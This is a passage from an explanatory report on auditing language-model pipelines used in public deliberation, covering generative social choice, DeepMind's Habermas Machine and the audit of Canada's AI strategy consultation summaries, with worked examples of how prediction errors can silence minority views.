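The researchers also tried a much simpler method, putting all the participants' written answers into one prompt and asking GPT-4o for five statements. The same 100 people rated that slate, and 78 of them felt represented at one of the top two levels. That is six fewer than for the algorithm's slate, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that a language model can write a representative slate about abortion than that the algorithm is needed to produce one.

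The 84 out of 100 and the accuracy figures below come from the abortion trial in the current version of the paper, not from the chatbot personalisation trial in an earlier version. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, a 2025 follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, describes the original trial as the one about chatbot personalisation.

### How the researchers checked the predictor

The researchers tested the predictor on ratings from the first 100 participants. For each person, they hid one of the five ratings, gave GPT-4o the other four and the written answers, and compared its prediction with the hidden rating. Repeating this for every rating produced 500 comparisons. The average error was 0.93 points on the scale from 0 to 6.

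The order of the ratings matters more than their exact size, because the algorithm picks the highest ones. When two real ratings differed, the predictor put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It did almost as well when both ratings concerned the same statement (83.3%), so it wasn't just learning which statements were popular.

These results are good, but the case was easy, because a person's ratings of four other statements about abortion reveal a lot about how they will rate the fifth, especially when opinion is so polarised. A predictor would have less to go on in the many consultations that collect only a paragraph of text. The averages also don't show whether the predictor was less accurate for some groups, and the researchers list bias against groups and viewpoints among the problems still to study. Because they published the responses, an auditor could rerun the test and split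 the errors by group.

The most important predictions, about how the first 100 participants would rate the statements the algorithm built from their answers, remain untested because those participants never saw the statements. The second sample rated the slate of statements, but the algorithm had made no predictions about those people. An auditor could test the predictions by asking the original participants to rate the slate.

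Some of the other reported results depend on the predictor. In 1,000 random groups of four participants, the best of four machine-written statements beat all four participants' own statements 79% of the time, with each statement scored by the predicted rating of the least satisfied member. If the predictor overrates a certain kind of draft, this comparison will overrate it too.

### How a mistake about 20 people can go unnoticed

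Suppose 20 of the 100 participants use screen readers and are the only people left in the final round. The pipeline has two drafts to choose from:

| Draft | Predicted rating from each of the 20 | Real rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Show reminders in a pop-up that users can close" | 5 | 1 |
| "Write reminders into the conversation and never use pop-ups" | 4 | 6 |

The algorithm picks the pop-up. If the 20 would rate the other four statements on the slate no higher than 1, the guarantee fails however people are assigned, because all 20 rate the missing statement 6 and the statement they are assigned at most 1, and their group is exactly large enough to have a claim.

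The pipeline's own figures would look fine, because it predicts that all 20 people will be happy. If the predictor is right about every other combination of person and slate statement, its average error across the slate is only 0.16 points, about a sixth of the error in the abortion trial. The held-out test might not reveal the problem either, because the predictor could do well on the five statements these people had already rated if none of those statements mentioned pop-ups.

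An auditor would see the problem in real ratings of the slate, but not from the average alone. If the other 80 people rate their statements 5, the overall average is still 4.2, between "very well" and "excellently".

"Generative Social Choice" suggests a more direct check. Participants vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and the organisers adopt the slate only if no participant's statement exposes a violation. For each rival statement and rating level, an auditor counts the people who rate that statement at or above the level and rate their assigned slate statement below it. If the count reaches 20, the auditor tries other ways of assigning people to the slate's statements before declaring a violation. The check requires more human ratings but no access to the model.

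The researchers ran a limited version of this check on the abortion slate, using the five statements from the simpler method as rivals. The largest group with a complaint had five people. When they swapped the roles of the two slates, it had nine, still well short of 20. But the guarantee covers every possible statement, and a statement outside the five they tested might draw a larger group.

### What follows when the answers are only roughly right

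The original proof holds only if the model makes no mistakes. In the follow-up, Boehmer and colleagues redesign the algorithm so that its guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. The new version first looks for statements that people would rate very highly, then lowers the required rating step by step.

It also limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements, and a group can claim words in proportion to its size. In a 100-word slate, the ministry's 200 blind participants could claim ten words, enough for "Pop-ups interrupt screen readers, so put reminders in the text."

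Four numbers describe how far the model's answers may be from perfect:

| Symbol | Meaning | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| β | The largest gap between predicted and real rating, over every person and every statement | That β is at least as large as the worst error found |
| γ | The share of the best possible statement's supporters that the generated statement keeps | That γ is too low, by finding a better statement |
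| δ | How many rating points the generated statement may lose compared with the best one | That δ is too high, in the same way |
| μ | The fraction of the permitted length that the generative query effectively searches | That it misses good longer statements |

The main theorem relaxes the guarantee in two ways. A group with a complaint must now be 1/(γμ) times as large as before, and everyone in it must rate their own statement more than 2β + δ points below θ. For 100 people and five statements of equal length, with β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1, the theorem guarantees that no group of 25 or more can all rate a missing statement of the same length at 6 while all rating their own below 3.

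The prediction error counts twice because the predictor can underrate a better statement and overrate a worse one. Suppose 20 people would all rate a statement 6, but the predictor puts them at 5. The algorithm won't accept the statement until it lowers its threshold to 5. At that point it may instead accept another statement that the predictor also puts at 5 but the same people would rate 4, so a one-point prediction error leaves them with a statement they rate two points lower. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm relying on such queries can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ.

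An auditor cannot put the measured error of 0.93 into this formula, because it is an average and β is a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 6, a single prediction that is wrong by three points makes 2β at least 6, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. The mistake about the pop-up was four points. A theorem that allowed for a few large errors would be more useful to auditors, but the follow-up doesn't include one.

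Testing a sample cannot establish the maximum either. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen predictions and finds none wrong by more than one point. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all predictions are that wrong. In the ministry's consultation, 1% of 80,000 predictions is 800. All 800 could concern the same draft, and a group needs only 400 people for a claim.

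Generative errors are even harder to measure, because nobody knows what the best possible statement is. An auditor who finds a better statement has shown that the query failed, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it succeeded.

Simulations suggest that typical results are much better than the worst case, though small errors can often break the exact guarantee. Boehmer and colleagues simulated groups of 60 people with random opinions on five issues and added random errors to the queries. With perfect queries, their most careful version of the algorithm never violated the guarantee. Prediction errors of up to one point on a 20-point range, combined with modest errors in the generated statements, led to violations in 45% of cases. These violations were usually far smaller than the theorem allows.

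### Tests against real votes

The follow-up includes only a small check against real people. Boehmer and colleagues took votes from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and found 51 people who had cast at least five votes for and five against other people's comments. They asked GPT-4o to predict how much each person would approve of five comments they had supported and five they had opposed. For 84% of the people, the average prediction was higher for the comments they had supported.

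This test is lenient because a predictor passes for a given person if it averages 3.1 on the supported comments and 3.0 on the opposed ones, even if it gets several of them wrong. Boehmer and colleagues ran the test on two predictors, both built on GPT-4o with different prompts, and both reached 84%. But the gaps between these averages for each person correlated at only 0.13 across the two predictors. Their predictions were mostly similar about which comments a person preferred but differed about how strongly, which matters a great deal for an algorithm that compares people's ratings.

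Boehmer and colleagues used the second predictor to judge the slates their new algorithm built, because they couldn't ask the people whose comments and drug reviews they had used. By its estimates, the new slates were better than those from four simpler methods. But 5 to 19% of the rival statements they sampled revealed a violation of the exact guarantee. Both predictors use the same underlying model and may make the same errors, so these results are much weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

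Language models can predict a vote's collective result much better than they predict individual ballots. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models vote on behalf of real people and compared the models' ballots with the real ones, scoring agreement by how the options ranked in pairs. Individual agreement averaged 84.5% for US national elections, but was under 6% for a vote on local projects in the Swiss city of Aarau, where people chose among many options. Agreement on Aarau's winning projects was much higher, at about 70% under two proportional voting rules. The models were given personal traits and attitudes rather than written opinions on each project, so the exact figures don't carry over to a slate.

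### What prompts and code add, and what a closed model hides

Published prompts can reveal choices that queries would not. In the follow-up, the predicted rating combines agreement with a penalty for missing detail:

predicted rating = agreement − (6 − specificity) ÷ 5

Both scores run from 1 to 6. A statement that someone fully agrees with therefore gets 5 instead of 6 if it mentions none of their details. Boehmer and colleagues added this penalty because language models tended to favour short, generic statements. The fix is reasonable, but it is also a decision about what counts as being represented. An auditor who sees only the final number might mistake the penalty for disagreement.

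The published settings also show that the theorem doesn't strictly cover the slates in the experiments. The theorem requires the algorithm to try every possible statement length, which for the drug reviews means every length from 1 to 160 words. Boehmer and colleagues tried only 17 lengths to save money. This may have made little difference, but a ministry that did the same could not claim the theorem's guarantee. An auditor would find the shortcut by reading the code, but might never find it by querying the finished system.

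An auditor can't reproduce a slate from the code alone. In the abortion trial, the researchers set GPT-4o to produce varied text, so the same prompt can generate a different statement each time. The auditor also needs the stored drafts and predicted ratings to reconstruct what happened.

GPT-4o is a closed model, so outsiders cannot inspect its weights or training data for signs that, for example, a wrong prediction came from a stereotype.

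The provider can also change or withdraw the model. Accuracy measured on one version may not hold for another, so it is good practice to name a dated version, as the follow-up does with GPT-4o-2024-11-20. The researchers ran the abortion trial three months before that date, so they must have used a different version. If the provider withdraws a model, auditors can no longer query it about a slate it helped to choose. A ministry that wants later scrutiny therefore has to store every prediction while the model is available, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

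Once the model is no longer available, an auditor can still run a replacement on the same 500 held-out human judgments and compare its error with 0.93. But those judgments are now public and a newer model may have trained on them, so a test on unseen data would need new ratings.

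## The Habermas Machine: a model fine-tuned to predict how people rank statements

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, also predicts how people will judge statements written by a language model. Generative social choice used a prompted commercial model for its predictions, while DeepMind trained its own predictor on people's rankings. DeepMind also published the human data, so an auditor can examine the judgments the predictor learned from.

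*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and a test of it on small groups in the UK. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

### From opinions to a revised statement

The system has two parts, both fine-tuned versions of a DeepMind language model called Chinchilla. A generative model with 70 billion weights writes candidate statements. A much smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion, is the preference predictor. A group of about five people answers a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" as follows:

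1. Each person privately writes a paragraph, 65 words long on average.
2. The generative model takes all the paragraphs and produces 16 candidate group statements.
3. The reward model takes one person's paragraph and one candidate, and returns a score. Repeating this for five people and 16 candidates gives 80 scores, which the system converts into a predicted ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
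5. The participants write critiques of the winning statement, and the system repeats steps 2 to 4 with the critiques added.

In the experiments, the researchers ran steps 2 to 4 several times per round, which produced several simulated winners. There were usually four, according to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplement. Participants then ranked them in a real vote to choose one.

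Those real rankings also served as training data. A ranking of four statements contains six pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict which statement in each pair the person preferred. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%.

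The voting rule is the Schulze method. For each pair of candidates, it counts how many rankings put each one ahead. A candidate that beats all the others wins. If the results go in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest victory. Near-duplicates cannot split the vote under this rule, which is useful when all 16 candidates come from the same model and the same opinions.

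An earlier version of the system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach is weak because it assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and because it may reward people who exaggerate.

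### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

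After the critique round, people chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68% of the time, across three cohorts with 1,692 participants in total. To test whether people preferred the revision only because they had put work into it, the researchers gave another 245 people both revisions that used their critiques and revisions that ignored them. People ranked the ones that used their critiques higher.

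Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, while 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

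A shift like that would be worrying if the model's slant had caused it. The researchers checked whether groups tended to move in the direction their statements leaned, and found no significant link. The estimated effect was positive, though, and a test on so few groups could easily miss a small slant.

#### Minority views

The researchers measured how much weight minority opinions received by using a text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers. They drew a line between the encodings of "yes" and "no" answers to each question and located every opinion and group statement along it. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so after the critique round they had slightly more weight than their share of the group.

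An auditor could repeat this check with only the opinions and the finished statements. But the measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with the position its writer reported. It also treats a minority as the smaller side of a yes-or-no question. In the invented chatbot consultation, the blind participant may be on the majority side. If the final statement opposes pop-ups only because they are annoying, it leaves out her point about screen readers, and this measure would not detect the omission.

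The 2022 study included a test better suited to her case. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left one or two people's opinions out of the model's input without telling them. Those people rated their agreement with the resulting statement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality almost the same. The statements therefore depended on what individuals had written. An auditor who can query the whole pipeline could run the same test on a particular group.

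### What DeepMind published

The Science paper's data statement lists the questions and the human feedback used for training and evaluation, all publicly available. It doesn't list either model's weights or mention code. The researchers preregistered their sample sizes and main analyses, and the supplement covers the prompts. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a third-party guide to the data, describes four tables: comparisons between candidate statements, final preferences, ratings of positions, and survey answers after each round. It mentions no reward-model scores.

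Unusually, outsiders can examine much of the predictor's training data but cannot run the predictor on new cases, because they have neither its weights nor a query service. They could prompt another language model to do the same job, but it would make different errors. When the researchers tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, it predicted people's rankings better than chance but worse than their own reward model. Newer models may do better.

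An auditor could also train a substitute on the published data. If the substitute predicted older participants' rankings poorly because the data contained few of them, the original might well have the same weakness. That would be a good reason to question DeepMind about it, but it wouldn't prove that the original has the weakness, since the same data can produce different models.

Critics have mostly questioned the system's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections from 2025. Volpe, for example, argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the training target, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation should achieve. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism, arguing that a group statement can record a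 disagreement instead of hiding it. These objections concern the design and do not test whether the results replicate. DeepMind's own team ran the repeat with a representative sample.

### How one wrong ranking can change the winner

Suppose three people discuss the chatbot reminder and the system has two candidate statements. Statement A is "Show the reminder once, at the start," and statement B is "Show the reminder every thirty minutes." With only two candidates, the Schulze method is a simple majority vote.

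| Participant | Real first choice | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | B | 0.4 | 1.4 | B |
| Office worker | A | 1.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Screen-reader user | A | 0.9 | 1.0 | B |

In a real vote, A would win by two to one. The reward model wrongly predicts that the screen-reader user prefers B, so B wins by two to one.

If the system shows the group only the winner, the participants' ratings will show that two of the three dislike B, but not that the system rejected a more popular statement. An auditor needs the losing draft and new ratings from the same people to discover that.

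An auditor can use the stored rankings to find which predicted rankings decided the result, by reversing one person's ranking at a time and recounting the votes. Reversing the parent's or the screen-reader user's ranking makes A the winner, while reversing the office worker's doesn't change the result. This takes only the predicted rankings and the voting rule, so the auditor doesn't need access to the model.

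The scores contain information that the rankings lose. The screen-reader user's two scores differ by 0.1, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 52.5% chance that she prefers B. The system counted this near-even prediction as a full vote for B. If the three predictions are independent, the model's probabilities give A about a 52% chance of winning a real vote. The 2022 rule would also have chosen A, whose average score is 0.97 against 0.87 for B. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues suggest accounting for this kind of uncertainty when combining the rankings. An auditor can use the scores to decide which prediction to question, but not to determine whether it was wrong.

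One wrong ranking can easily decide the result in a group of five but will rarely matter among 2,000 people. The follow-up proposes splitting large consultations into layers of small groups, where one wrong ranking could again decide the result. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, the system would merge the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and a last round would merge the ten resulting statements, for a total of 111 mediations. A single bad prediction could remove an objection from a table's statement, and later rounds would have no record of it unless someone passed on the original opinions. But participants could read their own table's statement and notice what was missing.

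### What the training data can show

The training data came from UK residents whom DeepMind recruited through an online crowdsourcing platform in 2023. The Science paper reports 2,473 participants, in 578 groups that discussed 1,630 questions, while the follow-up reports 2,110 participants. The two figures may cover different stages of training, but an auditor would want a participant list that explains the difference.

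People over 65 were under-represented. Tessler and colleagues report that the system worked equally well in the citizens' assembly, which suggests it can tolerate some imbalance, but they say targeted tests are needed to confirm this. A representative sample of 200 UK adults includes only 40 to 50 people over 65, so equal results for the whole sample could hide a worse result for them. The follow-up also warns that language models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English. An auditor who could query the reward model directly could submit the same opinion in standard English and in dialect, and compare the scores.

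Discarded data can be as useful to an auditor as the data a developer kept. In the 2022 study, participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded people whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent, keeping 1,028 of the 1,524 people who supplied training data. This filter removes careless answers, but it might also remove people who struggled with the rating page, such as someone using a screen reader. The researchers applied the same filter to their evaluation data, keeping 1,164 of 1,687 people. If the filter removed some kinds of people more than others, the evaluation would be missing many of the people the predictor had learned least about, which could make its results look better. An auditor of any later system should ask for the discarded ratings, with enough demographic information to show what kinds of people gave them.

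Auditors also need to check the training targets. Tessler and colleagues trained the reward model mainly to predict rankings, but also to classify statements by the quality ratings people gave them. Bakker and colleagues had already raised the possibility that people use "quality" as a stand-in for agreement, which could give confident writers more influence over the result. An auditor who knew only that the model was "trained on human preferences" would have no reason to look for this.

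### What participants can reveal and what needs records

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers how much people support each statement instead of asking them. To answer many of their questions, auditors therefore need both people's actual judgments and a record of the model's predictions.

| Question | What participants supply | What the auditor needs from the developer |
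|---|---|---|
| Do people endorse the chosen statement? | Their ratings of it | Nothing |
| Did the predictor rank the displayed statements correctly? | Their real rankings | The stored predicted rankings |
| Would a rejected draft have done better? | New ratings of the rejected drafts | The drafts |
| Whose predicted ranking decided the winner? | Nothing | All the predicted rankings and the voting rule |
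| Is the predictor less accurate for some groups? | Real rankings and group membership | Stored predictions, or a way to query the reward model |
| Who supplied the training preferences? | Nothing | Training records, including the discarded data |

Participants' real rankings test the predictor only on the statements they are shown. If the system shows the winners of four runs with 16 candidates each, participants never see the other 60 statements. The predictor predicted that all four winners would be popular, so participants' rankings of them cannot show whether it wrongly rejected a better statement.

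The follow-up proposes showing people their own predicted rankings during the deliberation and letting them correct any mistakes. The screen-reader user could then fix her ranking before it affected the outcome, without anyone inspecting the model. Few people would check 16 candidates carefully, so it would make sense to ask first about the predictions that were least certain and could change the winner. The system would need to keep its scores to identify those predictions.

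## Canada's AI strategy consultation: an audit from the submissions and the summary alone

In October 2025 Canada's government asked the public what should go into its next AI strategy. Over 30 days, 11,383 people and organisations sent more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge, used language models to sort the answers and help write them up. The government later relied on the result in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which describes its "pragmatic and prudent approach" as the one Canadians said they wanted.

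ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official report on the consultation, describes the pipeline. A survey tool analysed keywords and sentiment. Four commercial language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, and the department claims a success rate of at least 90% for the sorting. The report includes some of the pipeline's text, "paraphrased or taken directly".

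The department also published the answers. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that critics could therefore start work at once, without filing access-to-information requests. In the most detailed check, *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compares the answers on two of the eight topics with the official summaries of those topics. The comparison did not require querying the models or any other access to them.

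### How the audit scores a summary

The two official summaries have six sentences each. Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic, up to three, into one text. After filtering, 2,496 texts remained on education and skills and 2,757 on safe AI and public trust. These texts came from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom wrote about both topics.

A commercial model turned every text and every summary sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A person's coverage score is the highest similarity between their text and any summary sentence:

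c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of person i's text and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. Mahajan counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average.

Suppose the invented ministry published a two-sentence summary of its chatbot consultation: "Respondents found frequent reminders disruptive. They also stressed the protection of children." Five participants might score like this:

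| Participant | Main point | Similarity to sentence 1 | Similarity to sentence 2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Reminders break my concentration | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Parent | Children need the reminder | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Student | Once a day is enough | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Screen-reader user | Pop-ups interrupt my screen reader | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Opponent | Ban these chatbots | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

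The average is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the cut-off is 0.42 and only the opponent counts as excluded. The screen-reader user counts as covered, although the summary never mentions screen readers.

The auditor needs a baseline to judge whether an average of 0.56 is good. Mahajan drew six participants at random, used their texts in place of the six summary sentences and recalculated everyone's coverage, then repeated this 2,000 times. In the toy case, the auditor would draw two people, who would each score 1 because their own words match perfectly. If the other three scored 0.5, the average would be 0.70, and the official summary would be 20% below the baseline. These self-matches inflate the baseline in a group of five but make almost no difference in a group of 2,496.

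A separate test checks which concepts from the submissions appear in the summary. Software extracts key phrases from both, then looks for matches in both directions. If participants raise 20 concepts and the summary contains four, three of which participants raised, then 75% of the summary's concepts have a source in the submissions and 15% of the participants' concepts appear in the summary.

### The shortfall against random submissions

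Both official summaries scored below the baseline:

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, random participants' texts | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Shortfall | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Participants classed as excluded | 421 (16.9%) | 422 (15.3%) |
| Summary's key phrases with a source in the submissions | 76.7% | 83.3% |
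| Submissions' key phrases that survive in the summary | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries represent the population worse than randomly selected quotes would. But participants' texts may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to opinion. Everyone answered the same questions, and a single text could contain three answers, while a summary sentence is one line of official prose. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) reports that writing style affects how embeddings spread out even when the topic stays the same. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites two papers in which the embeddings of longer texts were closer together.

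A fairer baseline would be the random participants' texts rewritten as single sentences in the government's style. Mahajan's methods section lists a related check, which restyles the official summary to separate vocabulary from content, but the results section gives no figure for it. It would also be useful to compare the official summary with a six-sentence one that civil servants wrote without AI. Mahajan attributes the shortfall to the way language models summarise, but nobody has shown that people would have done better at the same length.

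The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. The average coverage from the random draws had a standard deviation of 0.024 for education and 0.022 for trust, which puts each official summary about 2.1 standard deviations below the baseline. If the draws roughly follow a bell curve, about 35 of the 2,000, or nearly 2%, would have scored even lower. Mahajan reports a probability below 0.1%, which would mean at most one such draw. The two figures are compatible only if the distribution has an unusually short lower tail.

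Mahajan also used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the submissions, taken together, would have to move to match the six summary sentences. The education summary was 1.6 standard deviations further away than the average random draw. The trust summary was 0.8 standard deviations further away, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Who counts as excluded

The overall exclusion rates are almost useless for judging the quality of the summaries. The cut-off is one standard deviation below the average, and on a bell curve 15.9% of scores fall below that point, so most summaries, good or bad, would have a rate near 16%. If a rewrite raised everyone's score by 0.2, the average and the cut-off would also rise by 0.2, and the same people would count as excluded.

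It is more informative to look at which people fall below the cut-off. Mahajan used statistical clustering to sort the texts into nine groups for education and seven for trust. A language model then named each group after reading the ten texts closest to its centre. These are some of the groups:

| Topic | Group | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
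| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
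| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan argues that exclusion is concentrated among critics of AI, and the scores broadly support this. Six of the 16 groups have names that express criticism, and these six contain about a third of the texts but just over two-thirds of the exclusions.

But the pattern is less clear than the paper's word "unambiguous" suggests. Only 0.7% of the people sceptical about AI in education count as excluded. Subtracting the exclusions in other groups shows that at most about ten of the 415 people in another group, "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", can count as excluded. Half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation counts as excluded, although the summary of that topic begins with transparency.

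One explanation is that embeddings capture the subject of a text better than its position. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) treats arguments about the same claim from the opposite side as "hard negatives", meaning wrong results that a search system easily mistakes for right ones. The 304 sceptics may therefore have scored well only because they wrote about AI and education. The official summary of that topic lists concerns such as "cognitive dependency" but doesn't mention that anyone opposed AI in schools, so the audit may have missed a real omission.

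Low scores can also mislead. Mahajan acknowledges that the measure cannot distinguish exclusion from fair generalisation, and gives the example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. The paper's abstract is less cautious and describes people with low scores as "effectively excluded".

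The trust summary shows why someone has to read the text. It ends by reporting "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demands for strict regulation. A human reader might think this covers part of what the distrustful group said, though people who doubt that anyone can hold technology companies to account might not feel represented by a call for more rules. The next page of the official report describes critics who warn of ethical, environmental and social harm. The audit left that passage out because it compared each topic only with its own six-sentence summary. Adding the passage could raise people's coverage but not lower it, because the score takes the best match. A fair baseline would then need more random texts too.

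The scores are least reliable for individuals. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, which put 86 to 91% of people in the same category as the first. Most people count as covered under any of the models, so overall agreement can be high even when the models disagree about who is excluded. At 86% agreement, if two models exclude about the same share of people, more than four in ten of those excluded by one are covered under the other. Mahajan has released an open-source tool that can generate pages where participants check whether a summary represented them, and with this much disagreement those pages could easily give someone the wrong answer.

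#### Writing style and missing responses

The fifth of participants who wrote least scored about 0.04 lower than others after statistical adjustment, while assertive writing raised scores by about 0.02. Among the people who wrote on both topics, 154 fell below the cut-off both times, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan suggests that some citizens may be invisible in AI summaries because of how they write. Alternatively, they may hold the same unusual opinions on both topics, or the embedding model may give their style low scores whatever the summary contains. The two topics share most of their participants, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

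The audit also omits some responses. Mahajan removed 71 French responses on education and 83 on trust, so the results cannot show whether the consultation served French speakers equally well. Another filter removed 91 texts per topic for having fewer than five words. This excluded any reply that said only "Please ban it", even though the audit is largely about neglected opposition.

Mahajan also writes that the data lack demographic details, which would rule out comparing groups such as older and younger people. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost writes that the published dataset still contains some demographic data, along with job details that could identify people. If that is right, a later audit could compare at least some groups.

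The paper is a preprint from April 2026, and some of its figures conflict. It reports Gini coefficients, a standard measure of inequality, of 0.183 for the education scores and 0.148 for the trust scores. But its averages and cut-offs imply standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.11, which would limit the Gini coefficients to at most 0.15 and 0.13, so some of the published numbers must be wrong. This doesn't overturn the differences between groups, but another researcher should rerun the code before anyone relies on the exact values.

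### Lost concepts and softened disagreement

Any short, accurate summary will show a gap between the two concept figures, though Mahajan calls this one "inconsistent with good-faith compression". The education summary yielded 30 key phrases and the submissions 2,272. In the toy case, a perfect four-concept summary would have a source for 100% of its concepts but preserve only 20% of what participants raised. The survival rate would be more informative if the audit compared it across groups, or with the rate for a human-written summary of the same length.

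Mahajan had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge 20 matched concepts per topic. It classed five in education and four in trust as softened, mostly ones about urgency, opposition or risk. It also classed one education sentence as reversing what participants thought. According to that sentence, people emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training", while the most similar submissions wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training focused on AI. That looks more like a weakened version of their view than its opposite. Mahajan ran each judgment five times and reports good agreement between the runs, but consistent judgments can still be wrong.

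Another comparison, which doesn't rely on embeddings, also supports the suspicion of softening. The minister had appointed a task force of 28 experts, and ISED analysed their 32 reports in the same way as the public's answers. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, gave the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and disagreements, and compared the results with the official summary. The experts disagreed about how quickly and how broadly to regulate AI, but the official summary presented trust as a settled goal. Geist's comparison was informal and also relied on language models, but anyone can check it because the expert reports are public and there are few enough to read. Scassa adds that people put a spin on things too, so the softening may not have come from a model.

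The official report doesn't give the number of people behind each view in the public's answers. The technology news site BetaKit counted keywords for its article *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* and found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. These counts suggest that both subjects came up about equally often, but they don't show what people thought, because someone who writes "stop this investment" also uses one of the economic words.

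### Finding the stage that lost a view

If careful readers agreed that the trust summary fails the 193 people in the most distrustful group, they would need no further access to confirm the omission, because the group's texts are few enough to read in full. But they couldn't tell how the omission happened.

The problem could have started with the questionnaire. One question asked how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies", which gave people who think the public shouldn't trust them little opportunity to say so. The models might then have deleted blunt answers while cleaning the data, or the list of themes might not have included outright rejection. Sorting errors are also possible. Even if the 90% success rate is accurate, about 6,460 answers could have been misfiled, and the whole distrustful group wrote at most 579 on this topic. A model could also have left the group out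 of its draft, or an official could have cut a sentence about them.

Each possible cause would show up in a different record:

| Possible cause | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Cleaning | The answers before and after, with a reason for each deletion |
| The list of themes | Every version of the list, including themes that staff merged or dropped |
| Sorting | The theme each model assigned to each answer, and any corrections by staff |
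| Drafting | The prompts, model versions and unedited output |
| Human editing | Successive drafts, showing who changed what |

Attard-Frost complains that ISED has not explained its prompts, data flows, classification criteria or review procedures, or identified which passages a model wrote. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how the classification weighted people's answers, a spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data. ISED has not explained how it measured the 90% success rate. It says outside experts helped refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions", so an auditor would also want the criteria for deciding which ones were meaningful.

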